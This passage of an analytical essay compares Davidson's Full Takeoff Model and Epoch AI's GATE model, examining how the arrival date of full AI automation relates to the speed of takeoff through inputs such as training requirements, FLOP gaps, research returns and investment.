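The correlation between arrival date and takeoff length within each set of runs cannot be inferred from the medians moving together. Suppose the baseline had only three runs, with arrivals in 2038, 2043 and 2048 after takeoffs of 4, 3 and 2 years, and the second set had three runs, with arrivals in 2029, 2034 and 2039 after takeoffs of 3, 2 and 1 years. Both medians are lower in the second set, but within each set the earliest arrival has the slowest takeoff and the correlation is −1.

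The two sets of runs show that the training requirement, together with the inputs that Davidson tied to it, moves arrival and takeoff in the same direction, so its contribution in the covariance formula is positive. The requirement varies by many OOMs within the baseline, so it raises the correlation there. The strength of that correlation also depends on the other inputs that vary, and some of them lower it.

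Davidson's personal forecasts have the same pattern. He started from the simulation and adjusted it by eye for things it leaves out. Sudden jumps in capability, which the model cannot represent, added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than one year. Delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks made other takeoffs about 30% longer. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* he gives these probabilities for the economy as a whole, on the condition that full automation happens by 2100:

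| Takeoff lasts less than | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

He describes the probabilities as "not robust".

### The 2100 cut-off

The arrival percentiles cover all runs, but the takeoff percentiles leave out runs in which AI has not arrived by 2100. In the baseline, AI arrives by 2070 in 80% of runs and the 90th percentile for arrival is 2100 or later, so the takeoff percentiles leave out between 10% and 20% of runs. With the lower requirement, they leave out between 1% and 10%.

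Pairing the two baseline medians therefore mixes two groups of runs. Among the runs that finish, the median arrival is around 2040 or 2041, not 2043.

The omission also affects the comparison between the two sets, since the baseline loses more runs. If all the missing runs had slower takeoffs than the median, including them would raise the baseline median from 2.9 years to between 3.5 and 4.3 years. The median for the lower requirement would rise from 1.7 to at most 2.0 years. (These figures come from interpolating between the published percentiles.) The difference between the sets would then exceed the 1.2 years in the table.

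But the missing runs may not all be slow. Davidson thinks that delaying full automation until after 2060 probably requires both a high training requirement and a narrow gap, and a narrow gap makes takeoff fast. He adds that poor returns to research could also delay full automation, and those runs would be slow. The cut-off therefore removes an unknown mixture of late, fast runs and late, slow runs. Leaving out the fast ones makes the correlation among the remaining runs look too high, while leaving out the slow ones makes it look too low.

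### A scatter plot without a coefficient

Davidson published a scatter plot of arrival year against takeoff duration, and another of the difficulty of developing AI against takeoff duration. He writes that there is "a strong relationship" between takeoff speed and difficulty, which is an input to the model, but this claim does not address arrival date. His summary gives no correlation coefficient for either plot and does not break down takeoff durations by arrival year.

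Because arrival here means the end of takeoff, arrival date and takeoff duration would be correlated even if start dates and durations were independent. That correlation would equal the standard deviation of the duration divided by that of the arrival date, which the percentiles let us estimate roughly. If we use the distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles in place of the standard deviation, the ratio is a little over 0.2 among the baseline runs that finish. A cruder estimate that includes the long tails gives about 0.4. A coefficient of 0.3 for Davidson's plot would therefore be weak evidence that early takeoffs are faster, while 0.7 would be hard to explain unless the inputs linked start date and duration.

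In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of the report's reviewers asks for the correlation of every input with takeoff speed and with the arrival date, across all Monte Carlo runs. The reviewer also asks, separately, for the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed, averaged over the possible values of those other inputs. Davidson's own importance analysis varies one input at a time with the rest at their best guesses, which can mislead if an input matters more in some parts of the range than in others.

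Users can change the code's rank correlations between groups of inputs, so they can rerun the simulation with Davidson's imposed correlations set to zero. Another command runs nine scenarios that combine conservative, best-guess and aggressive inputs with short, best-guess and long timelines. Each scenario pairs an arrival date with a takeoff duration, but the modeler picks the scenarios by hand, so they don't show how often each combination occurs.

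### Results from 2023 inputs

In roughly 3% of the baseline runs and 9% of the runs with the lower requirement (again by interpolation), AI automates all cognitive work by October 2026. That did not happen. This is only weak evidence against a probabilistic forecast, but those runs no longer belong in the joint distribution.

The inputs are also out of date. Davidson started from a world in which the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the AI market was worth between 10 and 100 billion dollars a year. He assumed that software efficiency for training advanced AI doubles every 2.5 years, which was deliberately cautious, since most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. He estimated that a shorter doubling time would bring arrival forward by two to five years and also speed up takeoff.

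The filter on present-day automation would need a bigger revision. It rejects any draw in which AI could already automate more than 5% of AI R&D, whereas Kwa's model for METR starts with 25% to 50% of those tasks automated in January 2026. The two definitions of automation differ, but if Kwa's range is even roughly right in Davidson's terms, R&D takeoff has already begun. A simulation that started from there would have to discard most of the baseline runs, because R&D takeoff begins in the 2030s or later in those runs. The remaining arrival dates would span far fewer years, and a narrower range of dates usually lowers a correlation coefficient even if the underlying relationship stays the same.

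The reviewer also suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions for the next ten years with what happened, but acknowledged that Davidson had probably fitted some inputs to those years. The reviewer further suggested picking out surprising predictions for dates as early as 2027.

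## The Full Takeoff Model: which inputs link early arrival to fast takeoff

Lowering the training requirement in Davidson's simulations brought arrival forward and shortened takeoff, but it also shifted every input he had linked to the requirement. To separate the causes, we can consider each input separately, then examine how he sampled them.

In the Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson ranks seven inputs by how much takeoff duration changes when each one moves from its conservative to its aggressive value while the others stay fixed. The ranking does not cover arrival dates. In the table, "inferred" marks a direction that follows from the model's equations; Davidson states the other directions.

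| Rank | Input | Change that shortens takeoff | Effect of that change on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | Lower | Earlier |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Narrower | Later |
| 3 | Penalty for doing research in parallel | Weaker | Earlier (inferred) |
| 4 | Returns to software research | Higher | Earlier |
| 5 | Ease of automating R&D compared with the economy | Easier | Earlier (inferred) |
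| 6 | Bottleneck from unautomated research tasks | Weaker | Earlier (inferred) |
| 7 | Scope for replacing training with longer thinking | More (inferred) | Earlier |

Six of the seven inputs move the arrival date and takeoff duration in the same direction, so uncertainty about them raises the correlation between the two, while uncertainty about the seventh, the gap, lowers it.

### A low requirement caps the gap and leaves chips in reserve

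A lower requirement brings arrival forward because developers have less distance to cover. It shortens takeoff partly because the gap can't be wider than the distance from the largest existing training run to full automation. The largest run when Davidson wrote had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is 11.5 OOMs higher, which leaves room for every gap he considers plausible, but a requirement of 10²⁸ is only 3.5 OOMs higher and rules out most of them. He also doubted that a run 300 times larger could produce AI that performs 20% of cognitive tasks, which lowers the maximum gap further. *Takeoff speeds report* gives his best guess for the gap as 2 to 3 OOMs if the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP, and 5 to 6 OOMs if it is 10³⁸ or more.

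A low requirement also leaves developers more room to enlarge a training run by using a bigger share of the world's existing chips. Davidson assumed that one run could use at most about a tenth of the world's yearly computing capacity. The largest run in 2022 was 3 to 4 OOMs below that limit. He expected this room to shrink to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold while the world's supply of computation grew about fivefold. After 2030, the model keeps the room constant until wake-up, the point at which investment accelerates.

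A takeoff that starts in 2027 may have more chips in reserve than one that starts in 2035, but the reserve is no larger in 2035 than in 2060. The chip reserve can therefore link arrival and speed in this decade, but it does little to explain a link among later arrivals.

Davidson works through a case without AI automation. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share of chips is rising and by 0.4 afterwards, and the rising share contributes 1 OOM in total. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the other sources of growth have to supply the remaining 3, which takes 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years (he rounds this to 8). With a gap of 2 OOMs, the share is still rising when takeoff ends, so takeoff lasts 2 / 0.7 = 2.9 years. Halving the gap cuts the duration by more than 60%.

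The same rates give the duration for other amounts of room:

| Gap | No room to raise the share | Room for 1 OOM | Room for 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 5 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 4 OOMs | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.7 years |

With the narrow gap, extra room makes no difference because takeoff ends before developers can use it. This depends on how fast the share can rise. Davidson thinks it could conceivably rise by 2 OOMs in a year, for example if one company bought most of a year's output from the chipmaker TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia. Crossing a gap of 2 OOMs would then take about ten months.

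He concludes, counterintuitively, that if developers scale up their training runs before AI becomes very capable, they use up the reserve and make such a jump impossible. He adds that early scaling could also make wake-up, and therefore arrival, happen sooner. That would combine earlier arrival with slower takeoff, so a change in developers' behaviour could work against the link between early arrival and fast takeoff that low requirements create.

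### Short, medium and long timelines

Davidson also ran the model with short, medium and long timelines, with the other inputs at their best guesses, and repeated each run without the speed-up from AI automation. These are the takeoff durations in years:

| Timelines | Economy, with speed-up | Economy, without | R&D, with speed-up | R&D, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
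| Medium | 5.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Long | 15.7 | 63.6 | 18.0 | 56.8 |

With the speed-up, longer timelines go with slower takeoff in both columns. Without it, takeoff in the economy is slower with short timelines than with medium ones.

The likely reason is a shortage of chips for running AI. Davidson warns that if the training requirement is low, there may be too few chips to replace all the workers. Research employs far fewer people than the whole economy, so a shortage should matter less there, and the R&D durations without the speed-up do rise steadily from short to long timelines. A low requirement therefore also has an effect that slows takeoff in the economy, but automation outweighs it in these three cases.

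### A wider gap slows takeoff but brings arrival forward

As in the four-input example, the gap weakens the correlation if the training requirement stays fixed, because a wider gap lets AI start helping earlier.

The model sets the compute needed for every other level of automation from this one input. It assumes that going from about 1% to 20% of tasks takes half as many OOMs as going from 20% to 100%. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, the thresholds are:

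| Gap | AI can perform about 1% of tasks | AI can perform 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 10³³ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 4 OOMs | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
| 6 OOMs | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |

Each extra OOM of gap lowers the 1% threshold by 1.5 OOMs. AI starts to contribute to research when training runs are nine OOMs short of full automation if the gap is 6 OOMs, but only three short if the gap is 2. With the smaller gap, people therefore have to make more of the progress without AI's help.

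Davidson calls this a trade-off between takeoff speed and timelines. A narrow gap gives planners more years to prepare before full automation, but fewer years to react between the first large economic effects and full automation. A wide gap does the opposite. Planners can get more of both only if some other input changes, such as the requirement.

His comparison with Bio Anchors, the earlier forecast that ignored help from partly capable AI, indicates how much that help is worth:

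| Requirement (FLOP) | Gap | Bio Anchors date | Full Takeoff Model date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

Davidson attributes about 6 years of the shift to help from AI before full automation and about 2 to faster growth in training budgets. Other changes push arrival back. (The Bio Anchors dates are for "transformative AI", a lower bar, so the table understates the shift.)

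Because the gap widens with the requirement in these cases, the first and last dates are 12 years apart, compared with 19 in Bio Anchors. Linking a high requirement to a wide gap therefore makes late takeoffs slower, but also somewhat earlier.

The cap on the gap and the trade-off together suggest that few runs should combine early arrival with slow takeoff, while late runs should include both fast and slow takeoffs. Early arrival usually needs a low requirement, which leaves no room for a wide gap. A high requirement allows any gap. A wide gap makes takeoff slow, while a narrow one makes it fast and delays arrival further. A single correlation coefficient would describe this pattern badly, because early arrival could be strong evidence of fast takeoff even though late arrival would be weak evidence about speed.

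Davidson also argues that a takeoff can last for decades only if full automation is very hard to develop, which would also make it arrive late. If AI that falls short of full automation can already produce trillions of dollars a year, investment will rise quickly and automation will accelerate research. Developers will then reach full automation within about ten years, unless the requirement for it is extremely high.

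### Returns to research

Davidson measures returns by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the shared equation for software progress, r is 1/β. His best guess for r is 1.25, half the 2.5 he calculates from image recognition data, because he expects slower progress on a goal nobody has reached before.

Setting r to 2.5 would bring arrival forward by about three years and make takeoff faster. The simulations sample r from 0.8 to 5. Above a threshold of 1, software progress can accelerate by itself once AI does all the research, even with a fixed stock of chips.

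This is the earlier condition that m must exceed β. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, so m is 1.

Software returns therefore determine how much human researchers achieve before takeoff, and during takeoff they also determine how strongly AI's contribution feeds back into better AI. Higher returns make arrival earlier and takeoff shorter.

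Hardware returns are not among the seven inputs. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research doubled FLOP per dollar 7.1 times between 1970 and 2008 and 4.3 times between 2008 and 2018, and he uses 5.2. Before wake-up, when cumulative spending grows by about 5% a year, this range implies that FLOP per dollar grows by about 22% to 36% a year. That difference changes the arrival date considerably over several decades but matters less during a short takeoff. Uncertainty about hardware returns therefore probably spreads out arrival dates more than takeoff durations, which makes any link between the two harder to see.

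The model also lowers both kinds of returns as technology approaches physical limits. If hardware is 6 OOMs from its limit and r is 2, r falls to 1 after 3 OOMs of progress. Late takeoffs start closer to these limits, so they should be slower. Davidson finds that this has little effect on the results if the hardware limit is at least 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar.

### The penalty for working in parallel

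Ten researchers working for ten years usually achieve more than 100 researchers working for one, because large groups duplicate some work. The model accounts for this by setting the effective research input to the number of researchers raised to a power λ. Davidson's best guess for λ is roughly two-thirds, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6.

This penalty barely changes the forecast as long as research spending grows steadily, because historical data on spending and progress determine only the product of λ and r. A modeler who assumes a stronger penalty must also assume higher returns to match that history, and the two assumptions cancel out. They no longer cancel when spending suddenly grows faster, as it does at wake-up. Progress then takes longer to speed up if the penalty is stronger.

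Davidson concludes that the penalty slows takeoff, but he does not report its effect on arrival separately. Since wake-up happens shortly before takeoff, the penalty should barely change when takeoff starts, and it should delay arrival by about as much as it lengthens takeoff. If so, it works like the automation factor k in the four-input example, raising the correlation between arrival and takeoff duration only because arrival marks the end of takeoff.

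### How early AI speeds up research

Davidson assumes that AI can automate research somewhat more easily than the rest of the economy. When it can automate 20% of economic tasks, it may already have automated about 40% of research tasks. He estimates that automation becomes an important driver of software and hardware progress, relative to growing human investment, at about 25% of research tasks, or somewhat more with bottlenecks included. Since 40% is above that level, research has probably already sped up by the time economic takeoff begins.

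If research is easier to automate, AI gives early help before takeoff starts, so arrival should be earlier and takeoff in the economy shorter. A wide gap also provides early help, but it does so by starting takeoff sooner and making it longer. Davidson reports how easier automation of research affects takeoff's duration, but not how it affects arrival. He names the head start from research automation as one of the two main causes of takeoffs shorter than a year. The other is a narrow gap combined with plenty of room to raise the share of chips.

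The strength of the bottleneck from unautomated tasks matters little before takeoff but a great deal towards its end. Before equipment becomes a constraint, unlimited AI labour on a share x of research tasks multiplies research output by 1/(1 − x)³ at Davidson's best guess for ρ, and by 1/(1 − x)² if ρ is −1, a stronger bottleneck. When AI has automated 10% of tasks, the factors are 1.37 and 1.23. At 80%, they are 125 and 25. Like the parallelisation penalty, the bottleneck should therefore move arrival mainly by changing how long takeoff lasts. Davidson's ranking covers its importance for takeoff duration only.

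The last input in the ranking concerns letting AI think for longer. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks such methods could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, or more. Including them brings his best-guess arrival forward by about five years. If longer thinking helps most with the hardest tasks, it also moves full automation closer to the 20% milestone and so shortens takeoff.

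### The aggressive and conservative runs

With medium timelines, takeoff lasts 0.4 years in Davidson's aggressive run, 5 years at his best guesses and 27 years in his conservative run, a nearly 70-fold range. At best-guess inputs, takeoff duration differs only about 4-fold between short and long timelines. Inputs that don't set the timeline can therefore greatly change takeoff duration, although the Monte Carlo simulation rarely draws so many extreme values at once.

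Davidson lists these durations without arrival dates. The dates are hard to guess because an aggressive run has both a narrow gap, which delays arrival, and high returns to research, which bring it forward. We therefore cannot tell from the three durations alone whether this group of inputs raises or lowers the correlation.

### The correlations that Davidson imposed

Everything so far follows from the model's equations. Before running the Monte Carlo simulation, Davidson also specified links between its inputs. He describes the strength of the three most important links in words and gives the numbers in a separate matrix.

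| Inputs | Strength | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in different areas of AI | Strong | If spending grows quickly in one area, it probably does in others |
| Training requirement and gap | Medium | If full automation needs an expensive kind of training, weaker AI may still automate 20% of tasks cheaply |
| Training requirement and investment growth | Medium | With a low requirement, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster |

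All three correlations between inputs raise the correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration. In draws with a high requirement, arrival is late, and the gap tends to be wide and investment to grow slowly, so takeoff is slow too. When spending on software, hardware and training runs grows quickly together, progress is fast both before and during takeoff. If spending in each area grew independently, fast growth in one would often offset slow growth in another.

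In the four-input example, the correlation between arrival and takeoff duration is 0.16 when the inputs are independent. It rises to 0.31 when the distance R and the speed s have a correlation of −0.5, and to 0.57 when R and the gap G also have a correlation of 0.5. These input correlations are invented, so the results don't estimate the correlation in Davidson's model, but they show that moderate links between inputs can turn a weak correlation into a substantial one.

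Davidson has good reasons for linking the inputs, but the links are judgments, and a forecaster who rejects them could keep every equation and get a weaker correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff. In a footnote, he says he probably set the correlations between inputs too high, which makes extreme outcomes too common. His method of drawing inputs makes extreme outcomes less common, because no input can fall outside the range between its conservative and aggressive values.

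### The filter links the requirement and the gap again

Another link comes from the filter that rejects draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of R&D. The 1% limit is based on AI revenues. People earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so automating 1% of their work would be worth about $500 billion, while estimates of the AI market were between $10 billion and $100 billion.

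The filter allows wider gaps when the requirement is higher. The 1% threshold lies 1.5 times the gap below the requirement, and it must be above the largest existing run. For a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limits are roughly as follows:

| Training requirement | Widest gap that passes the 1% test |
|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.3 OOMs |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 3.7 OOMs |
| 10³³ FLOP | 5.7 OOMs |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 7.7 OOMs |

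Even if Davidson set his correlation matrix to zero and drew the requirement and the gap independently, low requirements would still tend to go with narrow gaps among the draws that pass the filter. The filter, unlike the matrix, is based on an observation about existing AI, though it also depends on the assumed shape of the automation curve.

The 5% test for R&D may partly offset this. If the requirement is low and research is much easier to automate than the economy, AI should already have automated a good deal of research, so the program discards the draw. This removes some of the early-arrival draws in which a head start in research would have made takeoff especially fast.

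When a draw fails, Davidson keeps the training requirement because the distribution from Bio Anchors already accounts for AI not having seemed close to transforming the economy. Adjusting the requirement again would count the same evidence twice.

In his strongest case for slow takeoff, he considers the reverse approach, in which someone confident that the gap is wide could use it to set a minimum for the requirement. The program would then keep a gap of 6 OOMs and redraw the requirement until it was high enough. Low requirements and wide gaps would still never occur together, so the filter would still tend to produce a positive correlation. But more of the remaining runs would have late arrival and slow takeoff, and fewer would have early arrival and fast takeoff.

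*Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page on the model's website, offers a rough way to separate these effects from the overlap between arrival and duration. It gives a probability of 89% for full automation before 2100 and lists percentiles for the year of 20% automation, the year of 100% automation and the time between them. If A is the arrival date, B the start date and D the duration, then

cov(B, D) = (var(A) − var(B) − var(D)) / 2

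when all three variances cover the same runs. A positive result would mean that early takeoffs are faster even when the clock starts at 20% automation. Percentiles give only approximate variances, however, and the 11% of runs that do not finish by 2100 have to be left out of all three.

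## Epoch's GATE model: arrival and speed when investment responds to expected automation

Because Epoch AI publishes single runs of *GATE* rather than a Monte Carlo simulation, the paper contains no joint distribution of arrival dates and takeoff durations, and no correlation between them. It shows results as curves for a few illustrative settings, without a table of either quantity.

The online tool has presets that set the inputs to their medians, 5th percentiles or 95th percentiles, but these don't give the 5th or 95th percentile of the outcomes. The chance that even four independent inputs all fall below their 5th percentiles is about 6 in a million. An optional uncertainty setting doesn't give outcome percentiles either, because it only makes the simulated investor unsure how many tasks AI can ever automate. Every run still ends at the highest share the investor considers possible.

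Epoch AI writes in its documentation that, in its experience, the inputs that matter most are the training requirement, the FLOP gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. It says it plans a sensitivity analysis. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), published three months after the model's release, gives further results, but it plots economic growth against the share of tasks automated rather than against dates.

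*GATE* is still useful here because it explains why investment happens. Its planner invests for the returns it expects from automation, whereas Davidson assumed that spending would accelerate after "wake-up."

### From money to automated tasks

The model has three parts: compute and algorithms, the automation of tasks, and the economy. The stock of computing power changes according to

dQ/dt = I × H − δ × Q

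Q is the stock in FLOP per year, I is the value of newly installed chips at normal prices, H is the FLOP per year that a dollar buys, and δ is depreciation, 30% a year by default. Multiplying Q by software efficiency S gives effective compute. (A limit on waste heat also applies, but only at around 10³⁸ FLOP a year.)

Building chips quickly costs more than I. The planner's actual bill is

cost = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(a × I × H / Q + 1)^χ − 1]

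where a is the time it takes to expand production comfortably, 2 years by default, and χ sets how steeply costs rise, with a default of 4. These defaults imply the following prices:

| Chips added in a year, relative to existing stock | Average price, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |
| 300% | 100 times |

Expanding the chip stock by 300% instead of 50% adds six times as many chips but costs 160 times as much, so a planner who expects to need many chips is better off starting early.

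Research spending improves hardware and software, subject to the same law of diminishing returns as in the other models. As each technology nears its limit, its growth rate falls towards zero. By default, software can improve at most 10,000-fold and hardware 100,000-fold. After a 100-fold gain in software, software progress is half as fast as it would be without a limit.

Automation depends on the largest training run, C_T, which grows by whatever compute the planner assigns to training each year. AI can also do harder tasks by thinking for longer. By default this makes a run count as 10^2.5, or about 300, times its actual size. With C for the adjusted size, the share of tasks that AI can do is

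f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share at the start of 2025, 10% by default, and T is the training requirement, 10^36.5 effective FLOP by default. The share stays at f₀ until C₀, then starts to rise, and is 100% above T. The FLOP gap is the distance from C₀ to T in orders of magnitude.

As in Davidson's model, arrival is when AI becomes able to do every task, even if it does not yet do them all. When the hardest task first becomes possible for AI, replacing one worker takes about 10²⁹ effective FLOP a year, ten times the world's supply for running AI at the start of the simulation. Larger training runs eventually reduce this requirement to 10²⁴.

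The economic part turns labour and capital into output:

Y = A × E^(1−α) × K^α

Y is world output, E is human and AI labour combined with the task-bottleneck formula, K is other capital and α is 0.35. A, general productivity, stays constant. (The paper also allows for a fixed factor such as land, with no weight by default.)

In this model, automation helps research only indirectly, by raising output, some of which the planner then spends on research. The growth rate of each technology is proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.14, so doubling the spending raises the growth rate by 10%, and a hundredfold increase doesn't quite double it. This feedback is much weaker than in Davidson's model, where automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Potlogea and Ho say the model can't produce a "software intelligence explosion" in the usual sense, in which AI rapidly improves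 its own software without much growth in the economy. Software gains of several orders of magnitude in one year would require the economy to grow by more than 1,000% that year.

### A planner who knows what is coming

Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides compute between training AI and running it. The aim is to maximise the sum over time of

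e^(−(β − g) × t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person, g is population growth and β is the discount rate, 5% by default. The last parameter, η, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Its default is 1.45.

By default, the planner knows exactly how much compute each task needs and that AI will eventually do all of them. The program starts from an initial guess at every year's decisions, then adjusts them repeatedly to increase the total. It optimises over 160 years and reports the first 80.

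The prospect of rapid growth raises the payoff to investment, since AI could take over much of the $50 trillion of paid work done each year. But it also makes saving less attractive, because people who will soon be rich gain little from being richer. Under the standard rule in growth economics, the planner requires a return of β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. If that growth rate is 20% a year, the required return is 5% + 1.45 × 20% = 34%, or 65% with η at 3.

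At the default settings, the payoff from investing far outweighs the cost. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner invests 24% of world output in AI at the start, or about $25 trillion in 2025. The model's release announcement, *GATE*, gave the figure as 20%. The paper estimates that major AI firms spent about $200 billion on compute in 2024.

### The gap is defined as a fraction of the distance

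In *GATE*, the user enters the FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance, in OOMs, between the largest training run at the start (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and the training requirement. The default fraction is 0.55. With the default training requirement, the distance is 10.8 OOMs, so the gap is 5.9 OOMs.

The distances below come from putting the default values and the ends of the published ranges into the automation equation. They are not output from the model, and converting them into years would also require the planner's decisions.

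| Training requirement (FLOP) | Gap fraction | OOMs until AI can do 20% of tasks | OOMs from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36.5 | 0.55 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 10³³ | 0.55 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 10⁴¹ | 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 10^36.5 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 10^36.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 7.7 |

A higher requirement lengthens both stretches because of how the gap is defined. If the user set the gap as a fixed number of OOMs, a higher requirement would delay takeoff without adding any OOMs to it.

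Raising the fraction lowers the compute needed to reach the 20% milestone and widens the gap between it and the 100% milestone, while the total distance stays at 8.3 OOMs. With a fixed requirement, automation in the paper's equation therefore starts at a lower level of compute, although the paper says that a larger gap "requires much more compute before automation truly accelerates". Arrival should then come somewhat earlier, as in Davidson's model, but probably by less than it does there, because research responds so weakly to money.

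A rough calculation shows how much the definition affects the correlation. In the first version, a modeler draws the logarithm of the requirement and the gap fraction independently from normal distributions centred on the defaults, with the published ranges as 90% intervals. Effective compute grows at the same constant rate in every run. In the second version, the modeler draws the gap in orders of magnitude, independently of the requirement, with the same spread that the fraction gives it at the default requirement.

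| How the modeler draws the gap | Correlation of takeoff duration with date of full automation | Correlation of takeoff duration with date of 20% automation |
|---|---|---|
| As a fraction of the distance | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| In OOMs | 0 | −0.43 |

Using the fraction as the unit raises the correlation between takeoff length and the date of full automation from 0 to 0.70. The 0.70 arises because that date includes the takeoff itself. The correlation between takeoff length and the start date rises from clearly negative to about zero, so early starts still don't go with short takeoffs. Davidson got a similar effect by specifying a correlation between the requirement and the gap, which is at least visible in his input matrix.

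### How the other inputs move arrival and takeoff

The directions of the effects in this table follow from the equations, but *GATE* reports no set of runs that would confirm them or show how large the effects are. Takeoff here means the period in which automation rises from 20% to 100% of tasks.

| Change | Full automation | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Higher returns to research | Earlier | Shorter |
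| Higher limits on hardware and software | Earlier | Shorter |
| Lower cost of adding chips quickly | Earlier | Shorter |
| Lower discount rate or lower η | Earlier | Shorter |
| Weaker bottleneck from unautomated tasks | Probably earlier | Probably shorter |
| Less doubt that full automation is possible | Earlier | Unclear |

Most of these inputs therefore push the correlation up, as most of Davidson's did. The gap fraction is the clearest exception.

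The GATE paper and the model's documentation give different values for the returns to research. The documentation lists defaults of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, but the exponents in the paper's tables imply 0.44 and 1.8. The values differ because Epoch scaled down the paper's exponent on research spending to allow for rising prices but didn't adjust the other exponent to match. Anyone who rebuilds the model from those tables will get slower progress than with the documented defaults.

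The technological limits matter more in GATE than in Davidson's model. At the default requirement, AI developers have to cover 8.3 OOMs, and better software can supply at most four of them. Runs with a high requirement use up more of the available improvement before they finish, so their last OOMs should be the slowest. This adds to the tendency for late arrivals to have long takeoffs.

The bottleneck parameter ρ doesn't appear in the automation equation, so it can affect dates only through output and investment. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of tasks and displaced workers don't move to other tasks, effective labour rises by a factor of 1.9 at the default ρ of −0.65. At the two ends of the published range, the factor is 7.6 (ρ = −0.2) and 1.08 (ρ = −5). The choice of ρ therefore greatly affects economic growth, but it should affect the dates less, because adding chips has a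 steep cost and research responds weakly to extra money.

Doubt about full automation works differently from the other inputs. In one of Potlogea and Ho's settings, the planner initially sees a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. Once AI passes 30%, the planner knows that full automation is possible, so investment surges during takeoff, much like Davidson's wake-up. Progress is slower up to 30%, but spending has more room to grow afterwards, so takeoff as a whole could be longer or shorter.

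### Expected automation brings the investment forward

Without such doubts, the planner sharply raises investment at the very start of the simulation. Investment "precedes AI value generation", according to the announcement of *GATE*. This should bring arrival forward. It should also shorten takeoff compared with a world that never invests so much, because the extra chips remain useful. But it leaves little room for a second surge near the end, because a planner who already spends 24% of output on AI can raise that share at most about fourfold.

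The planner also has a large reserve of existing chips. The model starts with about 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year for running AI, which is 200 times the largest training run. If the planner moved all of it to training for one year, AI would almost reach the point where the automated share starts to rise, even with no new chips. At the default settings, takeoff can therefore begin within a year or two, and it takes up most of the time until arrival.

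Published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the default run. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median inputs produce an arrival date of 2034, presumably for full automation, the model's end point. Potlogea and Ho report that world output grows by 23% in 2027 and that growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, which suggests that AI reaches about that share in 2027.

By the automation equation, 30% of tasks are automated after 3.7 OOMs of growth, and full automation requires another 4.6. Capability would therefore grow by 1.2 to 1.8 OOMs a year until 2027, and by only 0.6 to 0.8 OOMs a year from then until 2034. Full automation would arrive in 2034 after a takeoff of six to eight years, measured from 30% to 100% of tasks. Both estimates are approximate, because the figures come from different dates and perhaps different versions of the tool. But the slowdown fits the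 model's structure, because the reserve of chips is gone after the first years, investment is already high, and software is approaching its limit.

In this run, then, foresight does more to bring arrival forward than to steepen the final rise. (The economy does the opposite. Its growth keeps accelerating, and by the announcement's account the gains come over roughly a decade.)

Foresight could also link arrival and speed across runs. If full automation is close, the planner discounts its benefits less and should invest a larger share of output in reaching it. A low requirement would then produce faster investment as well as a shorter distance to full automation. Davidson built a link between the requirement and investment growth into his input draws, whereas in GATE it would result from the planner's choice. A user could test this by running the tool at several requirements and comparing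 the investment shares.

### Objections to the investment path

Potlogea and Ho call the default run's growth "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The same figure startled the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

One objection is that a planner who counts every benefit to society will invest more than companies do. A company that improves AI software captures only part of the gain, because competitors benefit too. The paper addresses this with an optional setting that makes research spending less effective. Potlogea and Ho find that reducing its effectiveness by a factor of 10 barely changes investment in 2025, which makes sense if most of the money goes on chips, since the setting doesn't affect them. Adding doubt about full automation reduces investment from 24% of output to about 15%, still far above the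 actual level.

They suggest other explanations for the gap between predicted and actual investment, such as expected regulation and taxes, the cost of robots for physical tasks, and conformism among investors, but say they can't identify the main one. Even so, they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weak, because a model that overpredicts investment by a factor of about a hundred may simply be wrong about the returns.

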